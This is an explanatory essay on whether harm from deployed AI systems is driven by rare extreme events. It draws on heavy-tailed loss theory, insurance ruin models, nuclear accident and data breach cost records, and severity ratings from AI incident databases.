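# Is the Harm from Deployed AI Dominated by Rare Single Events?

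## When one event makes up most of a total

The single-big-jump principle is a result in probability theory about losses that occur separately and add up, where most are modest and a few are enormous. When the total is far above its usual level, one very large loss is almost always the reason, and the remaining losses look much as they would in an ordinary year. *Subexponential Distributions*, a survey of the mathematics by Goldie and Klüppelberg, notes that insurers know this pattern from fire, windstorm and flood claims. For other kinds of losses, a very high total comes from many ordinary losses that all ran a little high.

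AI systems in public use also cause losses, and it is not obvious in advance which pattern those losses follow. Most of the harm might come from frequent small failures that each hurt a few people, or from rare events that hurt a great many people at once, including events that have not happened yet. A regulator who expects mostly small failures will want to count them, but the count will be of little use to one who is worried about rare events.

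In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines polling fifty students about their heights and their Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet, which is a lot for fifty people, and the likely explanation is that many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The followers add up to 1,025,000, and the likely explanation is that one student is a celebrity with about a million. Wierman calls the first kind of explanation a "conspiracy" and the second a "catastrophe".

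### The insurer's reserve

The mathematics grew out of a practical worry, which was that insurers go broke. In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg proposed a model of an insurance company's funds, and the mathematician Harald Cramér took it up again in the 1930s. The insurer begins with a reserve u. Premiums flow in at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random moments, on average λ of them a year, and each claim's size is an independent draw from one and the same distribution, with mean μ. After t years the company holds

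R(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N)

where X₁, X₂ and so on are the claims and N is the number that have arrived by then. Ruin means that R(t) falls below zero at some moment, however distant. The ruin probability, ψ(u), is the chance that this ever happens to a company that began with u.

The premium rate c must exceed the expected claims per unit of time, λμ. *Multivariate Subexponential Distributions and Their Applications* (2015) calls this the net profit condition, and without it ruin is eventually certain, whatever the reserve u. When the condition holds, the probability of ruin ψ(u) is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as u grows. How quickly it shrinks depends on how likely very large claims are.

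### Light, heavy and subexponential tails

The tail of a loss distribution is the probability, P(X > x), that a single loss X exceeds a large value x. The examples here all use two distributions. For exponential losses with mean 1, the tail is e^(−x), so each extra unit of size cuts the probability by 63%. For Pareto losses with minimum 1, the tail is x^(−α), so each doubling of size divides the probability by 2^α. The number α is called the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The Pareto mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1 (for example, 3 at α = 1.5) and infinite when α is 1 or less.

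The chance of a loss at least twenty times the mean is about two in a billion if losses follow an exponential distribution, and about one in 465 if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5.

A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, however slowly that exponential falls, and light otherwise. The exponential distribution itself therefore counts as light. Within the heavy-tailed distributions sits the class that matters most here, the subexponential ones, which the mathematician V. P. Chistyakov introduced in 1964. Take n independent losses from the same distribution. The distribution is subexponential if, as x grows with n held constant,

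P(sum > x) ∼ n · P(one loss > x) ∼ P(largest > x)

where the sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Chistyakov proved that checking the case n = 2 is enough.

The right-hand half of the formula is true of any distribution. If each loss has a tiny chance p of exceeding x, the chance that at least one of n losses does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is nearly np. The left-hand half holds only for some distributions. Losses are positive, so whenever the largest exceeds x, the sum does too. If the two events are also nearly equally likely, a sum above x almost always includes a single loss above x.

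Pareto distributions are subexponential for every α. So are the lognormal (a loss whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and the heavier-tailed members of the Weibull family, which engineers use for failure times. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, write that the class includes all the heavy-tailed distributions common in applications. They also call the principle a "folklore fact", something specialists relied on before anyone had stated it exactly for the processes they studied.

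Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, says there is no consensus on an exact definition of the principle, and constructs a light-tailed distribution for which one of two losses still makes up nearly all of a large total. That distribution is close to an exponential, right at the border between light and heavy tails, so the exception does little to weaken the rule of thumb. Some statisticians also use "subexponential" in almost the opposite sense, for tails that are no heavier than an exponential.

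### Two losses

A case with only two losses shows why the patterns differ. Suppose the losses are independent and exponential, each with mean 1, so their total averages 2. The chance that the total exceeds 20 is 21e^(−20), or about 1 in 23 million. The chance that at least one loss exceeds 20 by itself is almost exactly 2e^(−20). So when the total exceeds 20, one loss alone is enough to exceed it in about 2 cases out of 21, or 10%, and the other 90% require both losses.

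This is because splitting a large exponential total between two losses doesn't make it less likely. The chance that both losses exceed 10 is e^(−10) times e^(−10), or e^(−20), which is also the chance that a given loss exceeds 20. The same is true of a split of 15 and 5, or any other. As a result, Lehtomaa notes, if two exponential losses add up to a known total, the first is equally likely to be any fraction of it, from none to all.

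Now suppose the two losses are Pareto with α = 1.5 and minimum 1. The chance that their total exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 15,700, and in about 99.5% of those cases one loss exceeds 1,000 by itself. The chance that a given loss exceeds 1,000 is about 32 in a million, while the chance that both exceed 500 is 8 in a billion, about 4,000 times smaller.

The Pareto result changes little if the threshold is lowered from 1,000 to 60, which is ten times the pair's average total of 6, just as 20 was ten times the average for the exponential pair. When the Pareto total exceeds 60, one loss alone exceeds 60 in about 93% of cases. The contrast grows with the number of losses. Wierman compares sets of twenty losses with mean 1 that happen to total 200. If the losses are exponential, the largest averages 36, or 18% of the total. If their tail is heavy, one very large loss typically makes up most of the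 total, and the other nineteen are unremarkable.

### How an insurer is ruined

For the insurer, the shape of the tail decides what a reserve can buy. With exponential claims the ruin probability has an exact formula. Write ρ for the ratio of expected claims to premiums, λμ/c. Then

ψ(u) = ρ · e^(−(1 − ρ)u/μ)

and if the company doubles its reserve, the new ruin probability is the square of the old one divided by ρ. Doubling the reserve therefore roughly squares a small chance. Suppose premiums run 25% above expected claims, so that ρ is 0.8. A reserve of 30 average claims leaves a ruin probability of about 1 in 500, and a reserve of 60 brings it down to about 1 in 200,000. A similar exponential decline follows whenever claims satisfy what actuaries call Cramér's condition, which in effect requires a light tail.

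Subexponential claims break that condition. Goldie and Klüppelberg give the formula that takes its place, a theorem that Embrechts and Veraverbeke published in 1982:

ψ(u) ∼ ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1/μ) · ∫ P(X > y) dy, with the integral running from u to infinity.

It holds exactly when the integral, scaled so that it is itself the tail of a distribution, is subexponential. Foss and colleagues explain where the integral comes from. Suppose the reserve climbs along its average path, gaining an amount a between one claim and the next. The nth claim can then ruin the company only if it is larger than u + na, the original reserve plus everything gained since. The chance of ruin is the sum, over all n, of the chance that the nth claim is that large, and for large u this sum is close to an integral.

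Integrating a power of u raises the exponent by one, so with Pareto claims the ruin probability falls like u^(−(α − 1)), which is one over the square root of u at α = 1.5. Doubling the reserve multiplies the ruin probability by only about 0.71. Halving the probability takes four times the reserve, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the reserve. With the same 25% margin in its premiums, an insurer facing these claims would need a reserve of roughly 590,000 average claims to bring its chance of ruin down to 1 in 500, where 30 average claims were enough before. No company could hold that much, so in practice an insurer would limit what it pays on any one claim.

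The two kinds of insurer also fail differently. With light tails, a run of bad luck ruins the insurer, and during that run claims behave as though the underlying rates had changed. For the exponential insurer above, claims on the way to ruin typically arrive 25% more often than normal and are 25% larger on average, and it takes about 120 of them to exhaust a reserve of 30. With heavy tails, business is normal until a single claim ruins the insurer. *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk* (Asmussen and Klüppelberg, 1996) confirmed this pattern, which was already folklore. *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal* (Korshunov, 2017) later proved a precise version for a general class of models that includes the insurer's reserve.

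So an insurer's accounts give some warning of failure when its claims are light-tailed, but almost none when they are heavy-tailed. The shortfall also tends to be larger with heavy-tailed claims. When an insurer with exponential claims fails, its shortfall averages one average claim. When the Pareto insurer with α = 1.5 and a large reserve fails, the shortfall has a 71% chance of exceeding the original reserve. The reserve has usually grown by the time the last claim arrives, but in about 35% of cases the company still can't pay even half of that claim.

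### Extreme totals, past harm and expected harm

That one event causes an extreme total does not mean that one event causes most of the harm. The single-big-jump principle concerns what causes a total that is assumed to be extreme. A second question is what share of realised harm, the harm that has already occurred, came from the largest event on record. This largest-event share is the largest loss divided by the sum of all losses. A third question is what share of expected harm lies in events that nobody has yet seen, where expected harm is probability times size, added up over every possible event.

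Ten thousand Pareto losses with α = 1.5 total 30,000 on average. The largest averages about 1,240, or about 4% of that total. An analyst looking at such a record would correctly conclude that the harm was spread over thousands of events.

The total has about a 1 in 1,850 chance of exceeding 100,000. This can happen practically only if an otherwise ordinary record includes one loss of around 70,000 or more, which would then make up 70% of the total or more. The principle is true of these losses even though the largest event is usually a minor part of the total, because the principle concerns extreme totals and most records are not extreme.

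The principle applies only when a total is far enough above its average. A total of 31,000 in the example would be ordinary, and no special event would be needed to explain it. For power-law tails with a finite mean, when there are many losses, an excess over the average total proportional to the number of losses is enough, and smaller excesses can be enough too. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) studies where the boundary lies for the main kinds of subexponential tail. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2018) points out that the principle holds even for milder power laws, with α above 2, where ordinary totals follow a bell curve and the largest loss hardly matters. It still holds there because it concerns only the rare totals that the bell curve fails to describe.

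Mathematicians have studied the largest event's share of the total since a 1952 paper by D. A. Darling, and *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects the main results. As the number of events grows, this share tends to zero if and only if the mean loss is finite. The decline can be very slow, and at α = 1.1, where the mean is finite, the share is still not small after a million events. The table gives the average largest loss as a percentage of the average total, and the share of expected loss that comes from the largest 1% of events.

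| Loss distribution | Largest loss, 100 events | Largest loss, 10,000 events | Largest loss, 1,000,000 events | Share of expected loss from top 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 6% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 19% | 4% | 0.9% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 63% | 41% | 27% | 66% |

When α is below 1, the mean is infinite and the largest loss's share of the total does not shrink toward zero as more losses are recorded. The expected ratio of the total to the largest loss tends to 1/(1 − α), a result that Nguyen credits to Bingham and Teugels. This ratio is 2 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 0.8. Two equally long records from the same source can show quite different shares, however much data they contain. As α approaches zero, the largest loss accounts for nearly the whole total.

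Money and lives are finite, so losses measured in them cannot have an infinite mean. In practice, α below 1 means that the average loss depends mainly on the largest possible loss, and hardly at all on the everyday losses that make up most of the record. A ceiling on losses also changes the principle, because some totals are then too large for one loss to reach. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) finds that such a total comes from the smallest number of large losses that can produce it.

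The last column of the table concerns expected harm and comes from a short calculation. For Pareto losses, the largest fraction p of events carries a share p^((α − 1)/α) of the expected loss. With p at 1%, that share is 22% for α = 1.5 and 66% for α = 1.1. A particular record can look quite different from the distribution these figures describe. In half of all records of 10,000 losses with α = 1.1, no loss exceeds about 6,000, yet losses above 6,000 carry 42% of the expected loss. An estimate of the average loss from one of those records would leave out a large part of it, and no one could detect the omission from the data.

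At α = 1.5, unseen events matter much less in the same exercise. Half of the records contain no loss above about 590, and losses above that size account for only about 4% of the expected loss. The result therefore depends heavily on the exact value of α, which analysts have to estimate from only the few largest losses in a record.

### What the principle assumes

All of this rests on assumptions that losses from AI systems strain.

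One assumption behind the simple form of the principle is that losses are independent, so no loss makes another more likely. If a single fault hits many people or firms at once, thousands of moderate losses can add up to a huge total. Such a fault is easy to imagine when thousands of firms run the same model. There are versions of the principle for dependent losses, and Vezzani and colleagues extend it to several physical processes with memory and with limits on the size of a jump. But they had to redefine the "jump" for some of these processes. They also describe the extension to physical processes generally as far from understood, so we can't assume the principle holds in a new setting.

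Another assumption is that all the losses come from one stable distribution. A century of flood claims may come close to meeting it. But AI developers replace their models within months, and people use the new models for things the old ones could not do, so losses from last year's systems are weak evidence about the tail of this year's losses. A longer record does not help much if its early part covers systems that have since been replaced.

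The remaining assumption, usually unstated, is that someone has decided what counts as one loss and keeps to that decision. Suppose a software fault costs 10,000 people $100 each. If each fault counts as one loss, this is a single loss of $1 million, which may well dominate the year's total. Counting each victim separately gives 10,000 losses of $100, none of which dominates. Harm from AI could plausibly be counted by victim, lawsuit or underlying fault, among other units, and a claim that rare single events dominate can be true under one unit and false under another.

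## Nuclear accidents and data breaches: what long loss records show

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) estimates the dollar cost of 216 civil nuclear events between 1952 and 2014, at every stage from uranium mills to waste stores. Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) account for 84% of the total. The paper counts events by underlying cause, so everything that went wrong at Fukushima after the tsunami is one event.

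*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), an earlier preprint with a smaller set of events, describes the costing method. The cost of an event covers destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death, all in 2013 dollars.

These figures are rough and have been revised by large amounts. The preprint puts Chernobyl at $32 billion. A year later, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) gave the team's new figure as $259 billion, which put Chernobyl ahead of Fukushima. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), from a group that included two of the original team, presented a new database that also counted replacement electricity and the safety upgrades that an accident forced on other plants.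 Fukushima came out slightly ahead again, although the ranges for the two accidents overlap.

| Version of the record | Events | Costliest accident | Its share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2015 | 174 | Fukushima, $166 billion | about 60% |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2016 | 216 | Chernobyl, $259 billion | about 51% |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2018 | 870 | Fukushima, $244–415 billion | about 33% |

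The largest event's share of the total cost can therefore fall by almost half, depending on what counts as a cost. The combined share of the few largest accidents depends much less on that choice. In the 2018 version, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania still account for about 80% of the cost of all 870 events.

Safety upgrades explain much of the difference. They make up $100–200 billion of the $110–225 billion that the 2018 database assigns to Three Mile Island. Counting them also brings the cost of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama to $32–54 billion, although no reactor melted down. The fire is not among the fifteen costliest events on the 2016 list, which goes down to $1 billion.

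### Estimating the tail exponent

The largest-event share describes realised harm. To say anything about expected harm, an analyst needs the tail exponent α, and the usual tool is the Hill estimator, which dates from 1975. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) gives the formula. Sort the losses from largest to smallest, X₁, X₂ and so on, and choose a number k of them to treat as the tail. Divide each of the k largest by the next one down, Xₖ₊₁, which acts as the threshold. Then take natural logarithms and average them:

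ξ = (1/k) · [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)]

The result, ξ, is called the extreme value index, and α is 1/ξ. This works because a Pareto loss above the threshold is at least y times the threshold with probability y^(−α). The logarithm of the ratio of loss to threshold therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so averaging the logarithms estimates 1/α.

The five costliest accidents on the 2016 nuclear list cost $259 billion, $166 billion, $15.5 billion, $11 billion and $3.5 billion, and the sixth cost $2.5 billion. The ratios of the top five to the sixth are 104, 66, 6.2, 4.4 and 1.4. The natural logarithms of these ratios average 2.50, so α, the reciprocal of that average, is about 0.40. Using the ten costliest accidents gives 0.54. The same calculation on the ten costliest in the 2015 preprint gives 0.80, because that list has different costs and some different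 events.

Even with perfect data, the estimate has a sampling error. *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) gives the Hill estimator's asymptotic variance as ξ², which means a standard error of ξ/√k. The standard error of α is the same proportion of α, or α/√k. An estimate of 1.2 from 25 large losses thus has a standard error of 0.24. The range of one standard error on either side runs from 0.96, where the mean is infinite, to 1.44, where the mean is finite and the largest 1% of events carry about a quarter of the expected loss. Twenty-five large losses are therefore barely enough to distinguish between these cases. For an estimate of 1.2 to be two standard errors above 1, it would have to be based on 144 losses, all from the tail.

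Lowering the threshold provides more data, but it also lets in ordinary losses that don't follow the power law, and these bias the estimate. Analysts usually plot the estimate against k, the number of largest values used, and look for a stretch where it is stable. There are also automatic rules, but they can be erratic. In *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), one such rule selected either the 54 or the 20 largest values from the same rainfall record, depending on how many smaller values were included in the search. The estimate hardly changed in that case, but it often does. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) concludes that no single optimal threshold exists for a given data set, and *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) notes that the problem is not limited to the Hill estimator.

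### The nuclear tail

For nuclear costs, the 2015 preprint estimated α from the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million. The estimate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold rose from $20 million to $1 billion, and the authors settled on 0.55. The published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) reports the same range. With 59 losses, the standard error is about 0.07, so α is clearly below 1 if the losses follow a Pareto curve.

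With α below 1, the average cost depends on the ceiling assumed. If nothing could cost more than Fukushima, the average event above $20 million would cost about $1.4 billion. With a limit ten times higher the average would be $4.0 billion, and with a limit a hundred times higher, $11 billion. (The preprint's table lists these averages under a different model, apparently because two rows are swapped. Its own formula gives them for α = 0.55.)

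With the tenfold limit, only about 1 in 200 of these events would cost more than Fukushima, but they would account for 65% of the expected cost. With the hundredfold limit, they would account for 88%. So on this model, most of the expected harm comes from accidents worse than any on record, and the exact share depends on the limit. Wheatley and colleagues found no sign of a limit in the data. They suggest that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars, roughly the hundredfold case.

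The choice to start in 1980 matters a great deal, because costs before then had a light tail and a median of $283 million, while later costs had a heavy tail and a median of $77 million. The authors think the industry's response to Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also think operators began to report more small events, which would lower the median without any change in safety. Across all years, a single Pareto curve fit poorly. A lognormal curve, which has a finite mean, fit about as well as two Pareto curves joined at $800 million. The upper Pareto curve had an α of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.16, so whether the mean is finite remains open.

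### Dragon kings

The same authors argue that the very worst accidents lie outside the fitted curve, and call them "dragon kings". Ouillon and Sornette (2012) explain the "king" part of the name by describing countries where fortunes follow a Pareto distribution except for the king's, which is many times larger than the curve predicts and has its own historical causes. In a reactor, the separate cause might be a cascade of failures that nobody can stop once it passes a certain point.

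The evidence is better for radiation releases. On a logarithmic scale where each step means ten times the release, most large releases fit a simple curve. But Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union cluster between 7 and 8, well above that curve. A model that treats these four as a separate group fits significantly better (p = 0.04), though the sample has only 15 releases.

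For costs, the preprint's test of the three largest accidents gave p-values of about 0.1, and most of its calculations still use the Pareto curve. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest accidents are dragon kings, but notes that its tests have less power on the 20 costliest events. The 2017 version reports a significant runaway regime in both costs and radiation.

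The cost data are at best suggestive of dragon kings. In the revised cost list, the second-costliest accident cost about eleven times as much as the third, which looks like a break in the pattern, but a plain Pareto tail with α = 0.55 produces a gap that wide between second and third place about 7% of the time. A runaway release also doesn't always lead to a runaway cost. The preprint lists Three Mile Island and Kyshtym at under $3 billion each.

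If they exist, a curve fitted to smaller accidents understates the danger. At the highest accident rate the preprint considers, the annual cost with a 1% chance of being exceeded is $116 billion under the plain Pareto curve and $332 billion if the tail becomes heavier above $1.1 billion.

### Objections to the nuclear data

Some of the strongest criticism comes from the 2018 team, Wheatley and colleagues. They describe their database as much higher in quality than the earlier one, with official sources for over 90% of events and a review by a nuclear engineer or similar expert. They also call it "improper and misleading" to count accidents at experimental and weapons facilities together with core damage at commercial plants. The fourth most expensive event in the preprint, at $8.2 billion, was a 1957 accident at Rocky Flats, an American weapons plant.

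Removing such events hardly changes the share of the largest accidents, but it can change α, because the Hill estimator uses every loss above the threshold.

Another objection is that reactors have changed. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* notes that accident frequency depends heavily on the period chosen, and that technology and regulation changed after each disaster. It reports a fivefold fall in the frequency of core damage at American reactors between 1992 and 2005. Against this, the preprint reports that cost distributions for 1980–1989 and 1990–2014 look almost identical. That is some evidence of stability, but the test mostly compares the middles of the distributions, and the question is about their tails.

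### Data breaches and the largest possible loss

Data breaches are far more numerous than nuclear accidents, so the sampling error is smaller. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and measured each by how many people's records it exposed. For breaches above 70,000 records, α was 0.7 ± 0.1. At that value, the largest breach would typically account for about 30% of all exposed records. The shape of the distribution stayed the same even as the number of breaches grew explosively until mid-2006.

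In a later study, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) analyzed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to early 2015. They first fitted a Pareto curve with no upper limit and got an α of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. They then found strong statistical evidence of a limit on breach size, at about 200 million records and rising. In their preferred model, which includes the limit, α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

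The limit on breach size matters because, without it, an α of about 0.5 implies that the largest breach makes up around half of the total. With the limit, a breach of 200 million records would be only about a tenth of the 1.96 billion exposed in the study. Harm is still concentrated in the 2015 model, where a tenth of large breaches exceed 10 million records and account for about 87% of the expected total. But at 76 large breaches a year, seven or eight would exceed that size, which is often enough to count and learn from.

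The authors warned that their estimated limit might not hold, because the method cannot detect a kind of event that has not happened yet. They noted that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 theft had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, fifteen times the limit. If that breach were added to the study's data, it would make up 60% of the new total.

Other researchers have fitted different curves. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that hacking breaches at American firms are becoming more heavy-tailed, and that either a Pareto curve with a limit or a lognormal describes them well. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reviews work that uses both families. The curves are nearly the same over the sizes already observed but differ for larger breaches, where an estimate of expected harm depends on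 them most.

### Marine liability

Insurance claims record amounts that were actually paid. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) uses large marine liability claims as its example of a very heavy tail. Depending on the threshold, the extreme value index ranges from 0.8 to 1.1, which corresponds to α from 1.25 down to 0.91. If α is 1.25, the largest 1% of claims account for 40% of the expected loss, and if it is 0.91, the mean is infinite. The claims are consistent with both values, and Albrecher and Beirlant call the existence of a mean "questionable". They write that in practice reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) cover such heavy-tailed risks for a negotiated premium.

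In some insurance records, the power law stops holding for the largest losses. In German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, the 15 worst years fall below the straight line that a Pareto tail would follow, and the fitted maximum loss is 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Claims handling can also thin the tail, because insurers inspect the largest claims most closely. Large claims can take decades to settle, so the most recent losses in a record are often estimates.

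### What makes a record usable

A loss record has to measure each event in a unit that can keep growing with the harm, such as money or lives. The official nuclear scale stops at 7, but Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 to match its cost. An analyst with only the official scores would see Chernobyl and Fukushima at 7, one step above Kyshtym at 6, and could not tell that those two cost about five times as much as all the other events together. For data breaches, the number of exposed records is a better measure but still imperfect, since a stolen password that its owner soon changes does less harm than a stolen social security number.

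Estimating how often losses occur also requires a measure of exposure. Nuclear analysts can divide accidents by years of reactor operation, which gives about 0.003 events above $20 million per reactor per year, or roughly one a year across 388 reactors. Breach researchers have no comparable figure for the amount of data at risk, so a rise in reported breaches could come from more attacks, more stored data or stricter disclosure laws. Nearly 40% of the events in the 2015 breach study had no recorded size, and if many were large, the estimates are too low.

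Finally, the hazard has to stay stable long enough to produce a few dozen large losses. Nuclear power took more than three decades to produce the 59 in the preprint's fit. Breaches came much faster, but their estimated tail changed markedly within eight years. When severe events are scarce, near misses can help estimate how often they occur. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, combine a large database of accident precursors with engineering models of how a plant fails. Estimates of a full accident's cost still have to come from the few that have happened, or from a model.

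## What AI incident databases show about severity

Public databases describe well over a thousand AI incidents, but few entries give a financial loss or death toll that an analyst could add up. Researchers have instead rated the incidents for severity, and those ratings are the main public evidence on how large AI incidents are.

### How incidents enter the databases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue built from news reports and submissions. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. This definition includes unproven allegations and near misses, such as an Uber test car running a red light.

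The database held about 750 incidents in 2024. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that its numbering had reached 1,618 by August 2026. The editors had added 148 of those in three months, partly by working through older news. For example, Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, searched the local press for earlier cases, and added a cluster of incidents from that small country. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. About half the incidents in the database involve deliberate harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that analyses it. The most common type of system involved generates fake video.

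The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that collects news articles automatically. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) divides actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and potential harm into hazards and serious hazards. These definitions distinguish near misses from actual harm, while the AI Incident Database counts both as incidents.

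Any incident database faces the problem of deciding what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and Paeth and colleagues note that an editor could file this as one incident or as one per family. The database's editors proposed classing repeated failures as "variants" if they share the cause and the system of a known incident. So a chatbot error that hurts thousands of people in the same way may add nothing to the count.

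The 2026 additions show how much the concentration of financial losses depends on what counts as one incident. Among entries 1471 to 1592, seven titles include an amount of money. Six describe scams or thefts of between about $2,000 and nearly $1 million, totaling roughly $1.4 million. The seventh describes a software platform linked to $75 million in scam proceeds, about 98% of the combined sum. If each of the platform's victims had a separate entry, the largest loss might instead be the nearly $1 million that an Ontario pensioner lost to a scam using a fake video of the Canadian prime minister. Seven amounts taken from titles are a poor sample, and AI may have played little part in many of the platform's frauds.

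### The severity scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's entries. It now covers 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. In the version described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms. In a second request, it rated each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

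The scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that it began with ten types of harm and now has thirteen. It leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. MIT FutureTech used a ten-type version with explicit thresholds when it asked experts how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. Three of the ten types have thresholds in deaths or dollars. The table gives the thresholds for physical harm and financial loss, and property damage has the same dollar thresholds as financial loss.

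| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | None, or under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

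Each step in the financial column is a factor of about 100, with an unexplained gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same amount of harm in different columns.

Spot checks of the 2025 version suggested that the model's rating was one or two levels away from a human's in about 20% of incidents. On this scale, being off by one level can mean a hundredfold error. The developers have since revised the tool, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now says it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Human ratings of an earlier set of 99 incidents in the AI Incident Database look broadly similar, with 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. Most recorded incidents are therefore minor according to both the model and human raters, but this is also true of nuclear accidents and is weak evidence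 of where most of the harm lies.

### What the Gini study measures

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, looked for concentration of harm in the tracker's data for 1,498 incidents in June 2026. Each incident had 30 ratings, for a total of 44,940, covering ten types of harm along three pathways: direct (immediate harm), indirect (secondary harm) and inferred (harm that the model deduced from the description).

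They used the Gini index, a measure economists apply to income inequality. It is zero when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. They worked out how to calculate versions of it for all three pathways together. Environmental harm had the highest value on their main index, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450), physical harm (0.438) and harm to democracy (0.420). Malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359.

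For each type of harm, the index measures how unequal the numbers of incidents are across the five severity levels. It does not compare incidents with each other. The index is high whenever nearly all incidents share a level, even the lowest, so a high value for environmental harm from AI does not mean that a few disasters account for most of it.

Environmental harm has the lowest score, 0.461. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* lists only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. If every incident were rated 1 on all three pathways, the formula would give almost the same score, 0.462.

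The same is true further down the ranking. Giudici and colleagues also scored how far the direct ratings for each type of harm lean toward the upper levels. Their second Gini index ranks the ten types in exactly the reverse order, so the most "concentrated" types have the least recorded harm. They warn that a high index does not by itself indicate "greater absolute severity" or more people affected. They still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention, but this evidence hardly supports that.

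### Ten incidents against 1,166

For direct financial harm, the study rates 1,166 of its 1,498 incidents at level 1 and ten at level 5. Comparing the total harm from each group requires an assumption about how much harm each level represents. If the levels are evenly spaced, so that a level 5 incident does five times as much harm as a level 1 incident, the ten level 5 incidents add up to 50 units of harm and the level 1 incidents to 1,166 units, about 23 times as much.

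If each step up multiplies the harm by some factor r, the ten incidents at level 5 add up to 10r⁴ units, because level 5 is four steps above level 1. This exceeds 1,166 when r is above about 3.3. If r is 10, the ten incidents do about 86 times as much harm as the 1,166. The ratings rank incidents but do not measure how much worse each level is than the one below it, so they cannot show which value of r is right.

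However, evenly spaced levels are the less plausible assumption. Level 1 means negligible harm, and it includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. A fake video of a politician can be rated level 1 for financial harm because nobody lost money. If all 1,166 incidents count as zero, the ten outweigh them however the levels are spaced.

The comparison also leaves out 322 incidents at other ratings. If all of them were at level 4, the last step would have to multiply harm by more than 32 for the ten to outweigh them. If all were at level 2, a factor of about 3.2 per step would be enough. If each step multiplies harm by 100, the ten outweigh all the other incidents combined, however the 322 are spread across the other ratings.

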